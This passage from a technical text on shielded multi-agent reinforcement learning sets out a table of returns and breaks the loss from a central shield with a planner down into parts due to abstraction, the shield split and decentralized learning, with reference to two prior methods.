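| Central | Detailed | Planner | 100 |
| Central | Abstraction | Planner | 94 |
| Component | Abstraction | Planner | 85 |
| Component | Abstraction | Learning agents | 80 |
| Central | Abstraction | Learning agents | 78 |

The abstraction accounts for 6 points of the drop in return from 100 to 80, the split for 9 and learning for 5. Comparing only the two trained teams would hide the split's 9-point reduction in the best achievable return and suggest a gain of 2 points instead.

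The 5 points include any loss caused by each agent observing only part of the state. To measure that loss separately, the designer can also train a single learner that controls the whole team under the component shields. Adalat and colleagues trained such a learner under an ordinary central shield and used its return as an upper baseline, so the gap between that baseline and the return of their separate agents combines the effects of the split and of decentralized learning.

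If the local shields come from small local models, as in Brorholt and colleagues' method, the designer can also split the central shield into local ones and find the best return under those. Suppose that return is 91. Then 3 of the 9 points are lost to this particular split into independent permissions, and the other 6 are lost to using small local models. Contracts might recover some of those 6 points, but recovering the other 3 would take a better choice of rectangles or communication between the agents.
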